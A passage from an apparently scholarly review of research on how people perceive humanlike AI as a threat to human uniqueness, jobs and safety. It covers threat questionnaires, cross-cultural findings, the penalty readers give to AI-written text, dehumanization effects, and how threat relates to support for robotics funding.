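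There is good reason to expect some of these findings to carry over to AI without a humanlike body. The Delta-Cray had no body, and Gray and Wegner predicted that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions could be unnerving in the same way. Grundke and colleagues (2024) cite similar findings of eeriness for smart speakers and autonomous cars with humanlike mental abilities. If the effect depends on a machine appearing to have a mind, it should also occur when the machine has no face.

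The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Participants in the Delta-Cray experiment were told that the computer could feel, whereas chatbot users see only text that sounds emotional and can decide that the chatbot feels nothing. People who regularly talk to chatbots may also get used to machines that sound emotional. Gray and Wegner thought that the planning computer had caused little unease partly because people were used to machines that act.

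Machines that seem to have feelings can also attract people. Waytz and Norton mention ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into simple questions. People became deeply attached to it, even after learning that it was a program. Müller and colleagues speculated that a robot with humanlike emotions might blur the line between humans and machines but also be easier to relate to, while a machine with complex reasoning but no feelings would not be relatable at all. If so, an emotional companion chatbot could threaten human uniqueness in principle but be less threatening to its user.

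The purpose of a machine probably matters too. Grundke concluded from three research projects that people respond fairly positively to machines with humanlike mental abilities once they have a concrete situation in mind. People seem willing to tolerate some aversion if the machine is clearly useful and not fully autonomous. The exception for full autonomy matters because companies increasingly sell AI agents on their ability to work without supervision. On this evidence, I expect autonomy to remain a source of threat for longer than emotional language does.

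### Which cues could signal danger

Autonomy is the cue most obviously connected to real danger. A machine that can disregard commands is harder to stop when something goes wrong, so people who become more worried when they learn that a machine can do this are responding to relevant information. Ability is also relevant, because a more capable system can replace more workers and do more harm if someone misuses it.

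A feeling of control is less reliable. It may reflect how easily a person can stop or correct a machine, but it can also depend on whether the machine seems respectful or how familiar it is. Someone may feel in control of an unsafe system or powerless in front of a harmless virtual character.

A computer's apparent feelings are weaker evidence of danger to jobs or safety than its ability or autonomy, though they can still suggest some risks. A person might become dependent on a chatbot that seems to care, or reason that a computer capable of fear could act to protect itself. People might also want rules to protect a machine that really could feel, but that would be a concern about harm to the machine. The Delta-Cray description included none of these possibilities. It mentioned only hunger, fear and other emotions, yet it unsettled people far more than the description of a computer that could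 act independently.

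## Who feels the threat, and how it is measured

The experiments on appearance, autonomy and feeling mostly compared the average reactions of groups, which don't show how much individuals differ. A threat that only some people feel could still affect politics if those people are numerous or vocal. To identify them, researchers need a questionnaire that gives each person a score. Several exist, but they measure different things, and some contain no questions about human uniqueness.

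### Questionnaires that ask about threat

The most common method, which Yogeeswaran and colleagues used, is to ask people how far they agree with statements about threat. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* describes a survey that applied this method to medical AI, with questions modelled on research about immigrants and ethnic minorities. One statement was "AI medical care will lead to a higher unemployment of health care workers." The survey also included a measure of symbolic threat, with statements such as "the uniqueness of my health condition cannot be recognized." But that statement is about whether software treats a patient as an individual, which someone could worry about without caring whether humans are special.

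People's answers to different statements about identity threat aren't always closely related. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 Americans using four statements on identity threat and four on realistic threat, based on those of Złotowski and colleagues. They used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely the answers within each set were related, and researchers usually want a score of at least 0.7. The identity statements scored 0.37, and only 0.50 after they dropped one about whether AI should be able to evolve independently of humanity. The realistic threat statements reached 0.72 after a similar cut.

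A score this unreliable contains a lot of noise, which tends to hide its links with other attitudes. If identity threat is harder to measure than realistic threat, it may look less important in a statistical comparison even when it isn't.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) had people rate AI applications, rather than general statements about robots, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). Its 12 questions cover four things AI can do: recognise, predict, recommend and decide. Researchers can adapt the questions to any field, for example by asking how threatening it is for AI to "recommend a medical treatment".

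The 891 participants came from a German online panel, and each answered questions about loans, hiring or medicine. They found AI that makes decisions the most threatening in every field, with average threat scores of about 4.1 for granting loans, 4.4 for hiring and 4.0 for medical treatment. AI that detects diseases averaged only 1.8. This fits the evidence that autonomy makes machines more threatening, but none of the questions concerns identity, so someone with a high score may just not want software to decide whether they get a job.

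Kieslich and colleagues also distinguished threat from fear. In their account, a person first judges that something could cause harm, and becomes afraid if they doubt they can cope with it. Ratings of threat predicted how afraid people said they were, but the effects were small (standardised values between 0.13 and 0.20), so a high threat score is weak evidence that someone is afraid.

Both methods mention the threat in the question itself. Some respondents may therefore first encounter the idea that robots threaten human uniqueness in the questionnaire, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Agreement shows that respondents find the idea plausible, but they may not have worried about it before or think about it again.

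Many measures also mix different threats. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) acknowledges that its measures of perceived harm and support for banning advanced AI combine realistic and symbolic threats. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* uses "AI threat" to mean worry about being replaced at work or losing the value of one's skills. Even when a study scores identity and realistic threat separately, the scores can overlap heavily, as they did for Yogeeswaran and colleagues.

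### Measuring belief in human uniqueness

Giger and colleagues designed their Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale to find out who is most inclined to reject humanlike robots. One statement is "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will never have consciousness." The others begin the same way and concern emotions, language, morality and whether a robot will always be a mechanical imitation of a human. None of the statements mentions threat. People rate each one from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

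Giger and colleagues tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. The average score in the second study, which had 330 participants, was 5.09. Participants agreed least with the statement that a robot will never use language as a human does (4.26). The journal received the paper in March 2023, so most of these answers probably predate the widespread use of capable chatbots, and agreement with that statement may have fallen since.

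The table shows how strongly the belief correlated with other attitudes. A positive number means that people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness scored higher on the other measure.

| Other measure | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to robots with human traits | 187 | 0.50 |
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | 187 | 0.34 |
| Religiosity | 187 | 0.18 |
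| Interest in science fiction | 187 | −0.26 |
| Seeing a robot as warm | 100 | −0.34 |
| Fear, disgust and similar feelings after watching an android | 30 | 0.49 |
| The same feelings after watching a mechanical robot | 30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Tendency to take other people's perspective | 100 | 0.31 |

The largest correlation may partly reflect overlap between the measures, because the attitude questionnaire also asks about robots with emotions. The two results on feelings, 0.49 and 0.15, suggest that the belief matters more when a robot looks human, as the boundary account predicts, but with 30 people watching each robot, the difference could easily be due to chance.

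In the seventh study, 63 people completed the scale and then rated the development of robots with human features, such as emotions and language, on a list of adjectives. Those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found it less useful (a correlation of −0.36), less ethical (−0.39), more dangerous (0.28) and worse overall (0.39). The paper marks all four correlations as highly significant, but a correlation of 0.28 among 63 people has a p-value of about 0.03. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 0.5. The ratings also measured whether people thought this development was good, not whether they wanted governments to restrict it.

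Believing in human uniqueness is different from feeling that it is under threat. Someone who is certain that no machine will ever have a conscience might find humanlike robots harmless. The belief is also hard to treat as simple hostility, because people who often try to take others' perspectives held it more strongly.

Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, replaced "robot" with "artificial intelligence" in the scale and gave it to 296 students in Poland in early 2025. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to accept generative AI as a coworker, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness. Discomfort interacting with AI was a much better predictor (−0.56). Belief in uniqueness was more strongly correlated with unease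 about AI that has human characteristics (0.50) than with willingness to accept AI as a coworker.

Sikorski and colleagues attribute the link between this belief and acceptance to people defending the boundary between humans and machines. They measured the belief and the acceptance, but not whether anyone felt that the boundary was threatened.

### When researchers ask

The order of the questions matters too. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reported six studies in which 1,128 Chinese participants considered working with an AI. In the last study, 178 people each saw a picture of a robot from either a more or a less humanlike set. They rated how willing they were to collaborate with it and later answered five questions about threats to human uniqueness.

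On average, willingness did not differ detectably between the more humanlike robots (3.90 out of 7) and the others (4.15). But the effect of robot type depended on people's threat scores. Willingness was 0.72 points lower for the more humanlike robots among people one standard deviation above the average threat score, with no reliable difference among people one standard deviation below it.

Yan explains why the study can't show that humanlike robots put off people who care about human uniqueness. An unsettling picture might have raised the threat score, or people who had just said they didn't want to work with the robot might have found it easier to report a threat. To test this, researchers would need to measure concern about human uniqueness before showing the picture, or change that concern experimentally.

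Asking about human uniqueness first can also bias the results. Giger and colleagues gave people the uniqueness scale before showing them robots, so the robots could not have affected their answers on the scale. But someone who has just said that robots will never have feelings or morals may then judge a robot more harshly to be consistent. Leaving a few weeks between the two questionnaires would reduce the influence of either one on answers to the other.

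In Yan's other studies, however, humanlike cues often made AI more appealing. In one, people were more willing to work with "an intelligent collaboration partner" called Archie (4.37) than with a tool called HAP (3.92). In two others, participants imagined either a humanlike or a mechanical partner, then read an article about realistic threats from AI. The humanlike partner was more popular by 0.88 points in the sample that read the milder article and by 0.51 in the sample that read the more threatening one. Yan cautions that the samples also differed in other ways, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to the greater threat. The instructions also made the humanlike partner sound more capable, which may be why people preferred it.

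### Religion, gender and experience

Religion might explain some differences, because a person who thinks that God gave humans a soul has a reason to believe that no machine could be like a human. The correlation of 0.18 in Portugal is in the expected direction but accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The participants were not very religious, averaging 3.13 out of 7, so a more devout population might show a different pattern. One of the four questions asked whether religious teachings should have a big influence on society, which is partly a political view.

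The link with science fiction has two possible explanations. Stories may make people comfortable with humanlike machines, or people who reject the idea of such machines may find the stories dull. Giger and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the first explanation. People who read a science fiction story before meeting a robot found the robot less eerie than did people who read an information leaflet.

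In the second Portuguese study, women believed more strongly in human uniqueness than men did (5.17 versus 4.62, about a third of a standard deviation). In the perspective-taking study, which had 100 participants, gender made no detectable difference once the analysis included age and perspective-taking.

A review by Jo (2026), *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, cites a large study that found a similar gender gap, with women more anxious about AI than men. Anxiety was also particularly high among retired people and those aged 60 or over. But AI anxiety includes worries about jobs and about learning to use the technology. Only one of the four parts of the AI Anxiety Scale covers fear of humanlike AI, so these groups may not feel a greater threat to human identity.

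The evidence on experience is harder to interpret. Jo reports that people who understand AI better are less anxious about it. The Polish students who used generative AI more often were much more willing to accept it as a coworker (0.57), but this may be because people who like AI use it more. Sikorski and colleagues did not report whether frequent users believed less in human uniqueness. *Beyond Overlap* describes conflicting findings on people who identify with AI. Some research found that they feel less threatened in their work, but a more recent study found no direct effect on identity threat.

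These samples are too unusual to show what share of voters feel threatened or hold any of the other views measured. Giger and colleagues recruited people by asking volunteers to forward the survey to friends. About two-thirds of their participants were women and half were students. More than a third of the Polish students were studying psychology or cognitive science. In the German survey, 82% had the country's highest school certificate, and the Americans surveyed by Pauketat and Anthis leaned liberal. Correlations from these samples may generalise better than averages.

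### Differences between countries

Researchers often expect people in East Asia to be more comfortable with humanlike machines than people in the West. One explanation is that Shinto and other animist traditions allow that objects can have a soul. Another is that Western cultures separate nature from human creations more sharply.

Some studies support this expectation. Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, compared the United States and Japan. According to Kamide et al.'s (2024) summary, Americans became less comfortable with humanlike robots and Japanese participants did not. Dang and Liu (2021), in *Robots are friends as well as foes*, compared the United States and China. People had more mixed feelings about robots that seemed to have minds than about robots that didn't, and the difference was larger among Americans.

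*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) reports more negative attitudes towards conversational agents in the United States than in China. It suggests that Americans may feel threatened by the agents' humanlike characteristics, but the researchers did not measure perceived threat.

Other results conflict with the expected pattern. In *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (2017), people read a story about a robot with various humanlike features, and Americans were more comfortable with it than Japanese participants were. This could be consistent with Castelo and Sarvary's result, because Americans might like robots more in general and still become less comfortable as robots become more humanlike. But the number of humanlike features affected Japanese participants' responses as well as Americans'.

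*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) is a larger comparison, covering 1,100 people in ten countries, but it measures anthropomorphism rather than threat. Its results also don't divide neatly into East and West. On a five-point scale, participants from Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated an AI as more humanlike (3.98) than those from the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, or by how much people had used AI.

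People in different cultures also agree to some extent. Giger and colleagues describe research in which people in Australia, China and Italy all attributed few human nature traits to robots. Views also differ within countries. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), African Americans' preferences shared features with both Chinese and European American ones.

Part of the confusion may arise because studies ask about different threats. People in one country could be relaxed about humanlike machines but worried about their jobs. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* proposes that employees in collectivist cultures may feel more threatened by AI because they see it as disrupting group harmony. However, the threat it describes is mainly replacement at work.

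A translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing as the original. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Threats of AI scale to samples of 654 and 1,483 people in China. Germans had distinguished between AI that recognises, predicts, recommends and decides, but the Chinese answers formed a single factor, as if people were rating AI as a whole. Even the single-factor model missed two of the standards for good fit that Cai and colleagues had set. A difference between the average German and Chinese scores could therefore reflect how people understood the questions rather than how threatened they felt.

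## Playing down what machines can do and redefining what is human

People who feel threatened by a humanlike machine may dismiss it instead of fearing it. They might deny that it has a humanlike ability, which leaves their idea of humanity unchanged, or decide that the ability was never important to being human, which changes that idea.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described a form of denial decades before psychologists studied it. Turing called one objection to the idea that machines could think "heads in the sand". It holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought this feeling affected most people who considered the question, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people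 do. He did not bother to refute the objection and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

Turing also answered people who insisted that no machine would ever do some particular thing, such as use words properly, learn from experience, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong or fall in love. People today would probably not make the first two claims.

In *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's laboratory in Paris, argued that people in the West use machines to understand themselves, and feel challenged when a machine does something that only humans could do before. Chess, for example, stopped seeming typically human once machines played it well.

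Examples like this don't prove that people are defending themselves. Many people once assumed that playing chess well required general intelligence, and it was reasonable for them to change their minds when chess programs showed that it didn't. To find out whether advances in AI lead people to redefine what is human, researchers need to tell some people about those advances and compare their views of humanity with those of people told nothing about AI.

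### Putting more weight on what machines lack

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, did this in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

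Their first study sorted 20 human traits into two groups:

- **Shared with AI:** logic, language, communication, memory, computation, following rules, predicting the future, recognising faces, and detecting sounds and temperatures.
- **Distinctive to humans:** love, happiness, desires, beliefs, morality, spirituality, humour, personality, relationships and culture.

To check how they had sorted the traits, Santoro and Monin had 200 people rate how capable humans and AI were on each one. As they expected, the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones. But the raters put humans ahead on all 20 traits, including computation. That is hard to reconcile with what computers can do, and it may be a small example of people playing down machines' abilities.

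In the second study, about 800 people read an article about either an AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Trees make a good comparison because they are also impressive and not human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect.

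With around 400 people reading each article, a difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The result is therefore good evidence that people's ratings shifted, but the shift may have been small.

The remaining studies tested other explanations. The third examined whether thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect. The fourth examined whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and obliged them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Santoro and Monin concluded that demand was not the whole explanation. In the fifth study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect. A bare mention gives participants less to guess from than a full article does, but anyone who hears that AI is improving and then has to say what is essential to being human could still suspect that the researchers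 want a comparison.

People who read about AI considered logic and language no less essential to being human than everyone else did, although Santoro and Monin had also predicted that they would downgrade these shared traits.

In a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT appeared. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances. The list of traits is also out of date. Chatbots now make jokes and write as if they had personalities, so some people might no longer consider a sense of humour or a personality distinctive to humans. If the AI effect depends on finding traits that machines lack, people would have to keep revising the list. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, predicts that people will continually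 search for what sets humans apart.

### Putting less weight on what machines have

People can make humans look different from machines by giving more importance to love or less to logic, without doing both. Someone who decides that love matters more than they had realised may still think that a person incapable of reasoning lacks something essential. But deciding that reasoning was never very important means giving up a quality that people once used to distinguish themselves from animals.

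Santoro and Monin found only the first change, but Xu and colleagues seemed to find the second in their three experiments. The 920 participants, all Chinese, rated seven abilities related to agency, including planning, communication and thought.

In the first experiment, some people read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third group read nothing. People who read about capable robots rated the importance of agency at 4.65 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.20 for those who read about limited robots and 5.01 for those who read nothing. The last two averages did not differ significantly, so the articles about capable robots seem to have lowered the ratings.

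The second experiment added a measure of distinctiveness threat, and the third tried to change that threat directly. In both, Xu and colleagues also asked about experience, the capacity to feel. The table shows how many standard deviations the importance of agency fell. The figures for the last two experiments were calculated from the reported F statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What the articles varied | Fall in importance of agency | Change in importance of experience |
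|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | How much agency robots have | 0.59 | Not measured |
| Second | 350 | How much agency robots have | 0.48 | None detected |
| Third | 330 | Whether robots' agency is like humans' | 0.24 | None detected |

In the second experiment, people who read about capable robots scored 5.10 for distinctiveness threat, and the others scored 4.09. A mediation analysis indicated that this threat accounted for part of the fall in the importance people gave to agency. Its estimated contribution was −0.082 (95% confidence interval −0.179 to −0.008), so it could be close to zero.

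The third experiment was meant to settle the matter by varying the threat. Everyone read about progress in robots' agency. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency like humans', and others that robots worked by fundamentally different mechanisms. The two groups' threat scores differed by 1.39 standard deviations, but their ratings of agency's importance differed by only 0.24. If threat drives people to redefine humanity, a very large increase in threat produced a fairly small redefinition.

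One article also described robots as having humanlike agency and the other described them as lacking it, so readers could have changed their ratings because of that information without feeling threatened. The three statements used to measure threat can't rule this out, because Xu and colleagues adapted them from Ferrari and colleagues' questions about whether robots blur the line between humans and machines, which don't measure whether people mind it.

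### Why the two sets of results differ

Xu and colleagues offered two explanations for the conflict with earlier research. First, Santoro and Monin's shared traits included computation and sound detection, which people have long associated with machines. People may already have considered these traits unimportant to being human, so the ratings could not fall much further. Second, for experience, Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had not, whereas Xu and colleagues' second and third experiments reminded everyone of robots. If any reminder of robots makes feeling seem more important, both groups in those experiments would have rated it highly.

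The second explanation is plausible, but the first is only partly convincing. Santoro and Monin's shared traits also included communicating and using language, which are not trivial, and communication was among the abilities that Xu and colleagues used. Santoro and Monin also treated being moral as distinctive to humans, whereas Xu and colleagues counted morality as part of agency, which capable robots threaten. An average across seven abilities can't show whether morality became less important.

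A bigger difference is how the researchers phrased the question. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait was to being human. Xu and colleagues asked which abilities were "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). Suppose a woman thinks communication is essential for humans and irrelevant to robots, and answers 7. After reading about ChatGPT, she decides it is essential for both and answers 4. Her score falls by three points, although she thinks communication is just as essential for humans as before.

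The experiments can't show whether participants devalued agency or recognised that robots need it too. Even the group that read about capable robots averaged above 4, so they still considered agency more essential for humans. The evidence that people raise the importance of distinctive traits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lower the importance of shared ones. Xu and colleagues note that a 2020 study of human-machine comparisons by Cha and colleagues also found no drop in the importance of the threatened traits.

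### Marking down work made by AI

People can also play down what machines do by judging the machines' work more harshly. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, everyone read text written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a person had. The average penalty for the AI label was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

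The text was the same under both labels, so the penalty can't be a response to bad writing. This was especially clear in the last experiment, which used five prize-winning stories from a writing competition, dating from 2018 to 2022. Readers who thought AI had written them found them less appealing, and the penalty was almost identical when readers thought a person had written them with AI's help.

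If people mark AI writing down to protect human uniqueness, the penalty should be larger when the writing or the machine seems more human. Raj and colleagues tried many variations on this idea:

- They used first-person and third-person writing, poems and prose, and stories about humans, animals, aliens and robots. None of these changed the penalty consistently.
- They had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional capabilities before judging a story. This did not make the penalty detectably larger than articles about AI's cognitive capabilities or quantum computing did.
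- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This increased the penalty for how appealing people found the writing in one experiment, but two later experiments failed to repeat the result.

Those two later experiments, with 909 and 908 participants, also measured identity threat directly, but it did not account for the penalty in either one. Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, including these two, so *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* treats authenticity as the main explanation. Readers may find a story less worth reading if they believe that nobody lived through or meant what it describes.

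*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites Millet and colleagues' finding that bias against creative work made with AI was strongest among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human and essential to being human. It also cites findings that moral disgust helps explain negative reactions to such work.

These results are compatible if belief in uniqueness matters more than a feeling of threat. A person who is sure that only humans can create may find an AI poem hollow without being worried by it. Such a person may even see authenticity as part of what is unique to humans, which would make the two difficult to separate. But the direct test of identity threat came out negative twice, which counts against explaining the bias against AI-made work as a defence against a threat to humanity.

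The penalty may also affect what people say more than what they do. In a separate experiment, 654 people judged a short story, and those who thought AI had written it rated it lower than those who thought a human had. But they spent just as long reading it and were just as willing to pay or work to finish it. This was true even of participants who said they valued human writing more.

### Seeing other people as less human

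In the studies described so far, humanlike machines led people either to emphasise what is special about humans or to value the machine's work less. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that such machines can also make other people seem less human. Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation, in which people judge two things as more alike once they place them in a similar category. When a machine seems to have emotions, people place it closer to the human category. They still think it has much less of a mind than a person does, so including it lowers their impression of humans in general.

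In the first of their five main studies, 195 people watched a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it. Everyone then considered three ways of treating workers badly: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Support for these practices averaged 3.04 out of 7 in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group.

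A later study of 651 participants examined which kind of machine ability leads people to dehumanize others. Participants read about a therapy program that responds to emotions, a program that makes sophisticated medical diagnoses, or a simple survey tool. They then rated people in general on statements such as one that describes a person as cold and mechanical, like a robot. Dehumanization was higher after the therapy program (3.12) than after the diagnosis program (2.92) or the survey tool (2.86), and the last two did not differ significantly. This fits the evidence that people distinguish themselves from machines more by feeling than by thinking.

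In one of two studies that involved real money, 280 people read an article claiming that AI was either very good at understanding emotions or quite limited in doing so. They then placed AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human. Those who read about emotionally capable AI placed AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and the stranger lower (78 versus 83). All participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of those who had read about AI's limits.

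The gift card result could also have arisen because a glowing article about AI made a technology company more attractive than Costco, the alternative. The other study avoided this problem because its 331 participants chose whether to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% donated after reading about an emotionally responsive virtual assistant, and about 50% after reading about one that summarised a customer's details for a human operator. But only the second description mentioned the operator, which may have reminded readers of the people they could help.

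Kim and McGill tested whether threat could explain their findings. In their second study, of 451 participants, they measured threat using statements adapted from the research on disobedient robots. Taking these answers into account did not change the results.

In the same study, some participants read that Atlas could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray, which made the robot seem less comparable to a person. The effect then reversed, and these participants dehumanized others less after watching Atlas dance than after watching it do parkour. A robot with plainly nonhuman powers seems to make people look more human by contrast, which may be related to Jackson and colleagues' finding that thinking about robot workers reduced prejudice between human groups.

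Most of these effects were between a fifth and two-fifths of a standard deviation, and several were only just statistically significant. Kim and McGill registered all the studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected favourable analyses. They also avoided androids, and suggest that a robot that looks almost exactly like a person might threaten human identity and lead people to see one another as *more* human. Assimilation may therefore apply mainly to machines that seem to feel but don't look human.

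Assimilation and the AI effect can both occur. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how human other people seem. Someone could read about an emotional chatbot, conclude that love is the most important part of being human, and still think the average stranger is rather cold.

### Whether dismissal makes AI seem less risky

None of these studies found that people who redefined humanity, marked down AI's work or dehumanized others judged AI to be less risky, so it is an inference that people who play AI down also worry about it less. Someone who thinks that a language model only imitates what it has read might conclude that it can't do anything dangerous. Wang's ten studies connect a sense of threat with denying AI's competence, but a person can think a system incompetent without thinking it safe.

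The inference is weakest for people who redefine humanity, because they don't need to deny what machines can do. Someone who says that love matters more than logic may accept that AI reasons better than people do, and fear it for that reason. Santoro and Monin's readers gave distinctively human traits higher ratings without lowering their ratings of the traits humans share with machines, so they still had a reason to care about machines that surpass humans at logic.

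Denying a machine's abilities has a clearer connection to risk, but it matters which abilities people deny. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and rated AI systems' agency between that of inanimate objects and ants. Yet they considered a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can evidently think a machine has almost no mind and still hold it responsible for harm.

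What people say about a machine may also differ from how they respond to it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of how interactions with AI carry over to interactions between people, notes that people are not always aware of attributing a mind to an AI. Someone who insists that a chatbot feels nothing might still trust it as they would a friend, and overlook the risks of doing so.

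Xu and colleagues suggest that redefining humanity could postpone opposition. If robots come to imitate people fully, people will have no unique trait left to claim, and they might become hostile and resist the technology. This is speculation too, but if it is right, the same person could dismiss AI at first and want it restricted later. To test the simpler claim, researchers could have people read about AI or about trees, as Santoro and Monin did, and then ask them how likely AI is to cause specific harms. The experiment could also indicate whether the reaction contributes to the public's underestimation of AI progress, and whether dismissing AI weakens political support for regulating it.

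## Experiments linking the threat to support for restrictions

Few researchers have tested experimentally whether humanlike machines change what people want governments to do. Such experiments vary what people see or read about a machine and then measure their views on policy. The 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a humanlike robot creates a sense of threat that then affects a political opinion, although the opinion concerned research funding.

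### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran and colleagues made four versions of a four-minute documentary-style video. Each showed robots cleaning, driving and looking after elderly people, and included a one-minute interview with a robot. Two versions featured Geminoid HI-2, an android made to look like the engineer who created it, and the other two featured NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. Both robots spoke the same words in the same recorded voice.

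The versions also differed in whether participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that the robots could do these things. In a pilot study, 85 people had rated the android as more humanlike than NAO (5.10 versus 4.05 out of 7) but about equally capable, so differences in responses to the two robots in the main experiment probably come from the robots' appearance.

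The 311 American participants each watched one version, then rated how much robots in general threatened jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat) and human uniqueness (identity threat). They then read about the National Robotics Initiative, a US government research programme, and rated their support for the initiative and for spending taxpayers' money on robotics research, each on a scale from 1 (extremely oppose) to 10 (extremely favor).

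| Average score | Android, outperforms humans | Humanoid, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Humanoid, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 5.21 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on identity threat and about half a standard deviation higher on realistic threat. Their support for robotics research was also 0.73 points lower, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The evidence for this last difference is borderline (p = 0.05), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 1.5 points.

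Among people who heard no comparison with humans, the two robots produced similar levels of both threats. Support for research again differed by 0.73 points, but in the opposite direction, with people who saw the android more supportive (p = 0.07). Averaged across the two versions, support was 5.53 for each robot. So the android's appearance did not reduce support overall, and any reduction depended on the claim that robots outperform people.

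The reversal does not fit well with the idea that threat drives support. The correlation between realistic threat and support suggests that each extra point of threat went with roughly 0.8 fewer points of support. Differences in realistic threat would therefore predict a drop of about 0.5 points for the android that outperforms humans, which is most of the actual drop. But they would predict a rise of only about 0.1 points for the android in the other version, and the actual rise was 0.73. Perhaps people see an android that can play tennis as an impressive return on research money, but no longer do once they hear that it plays better than they do. One or both differences may also have arisen by chance.

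Even a clear result would be weak evidence about support for regulation, since someone who wants strict rules for robots might also want the government to fund research into making them safer. Participants had also just read that the Department of Defense was one of the initiative's backers, which may have lowered some participants' support. The group with the lowest support averaged 5.12, close to the middle of the scale, so its members were more undecided than opposed.

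### Which threat goes with lower support

Because Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured both threats, we can ask which of them is more closely tied to opposition. They reported three correlations:

- 0.65 between identity threat and realistic threat
- −0.45 between realistic threat and support for research
- −0.30 between identity threat and support for research

Based on the last figure, people who feel human uniqueness is under threat seem less willing to fund robotics. But they also tend to worry about jobs and safety, and that worry could be the real reason. A partial correlation helps check this by estimating how closely two measures are related among people with the same score on a third. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only the three published figures.

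Let *a* be the correlation between identity threat and support (−0.30), *b* the correlation between realistic threat and support (−0.45), and *c* the correlation between the two threats (0.65). The partial correlation between identity threat and support, holding realistic threat constant, is:

(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

1. Multiplying *b* by *c* gives −0.2925. This is the correlation we would expect between identity threat and support if realistic threat were the only thing connecting them.
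2. Subtracting this from *a* leaves −0.0075, so almost nothing remains to explain.
3. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.7975 × 0.5775), or about 0.68.
4. Dividing −0.0075 by 0.68 gives about −0.01.

Swapping *a* and *b* in the formula gives the partial correlation between realistic threat and support, holding identity threat constant. The numerator is −0.45 + 0.195, or −0.255, and the denominator is about 0.72, so the partial correlation is about −0.35.

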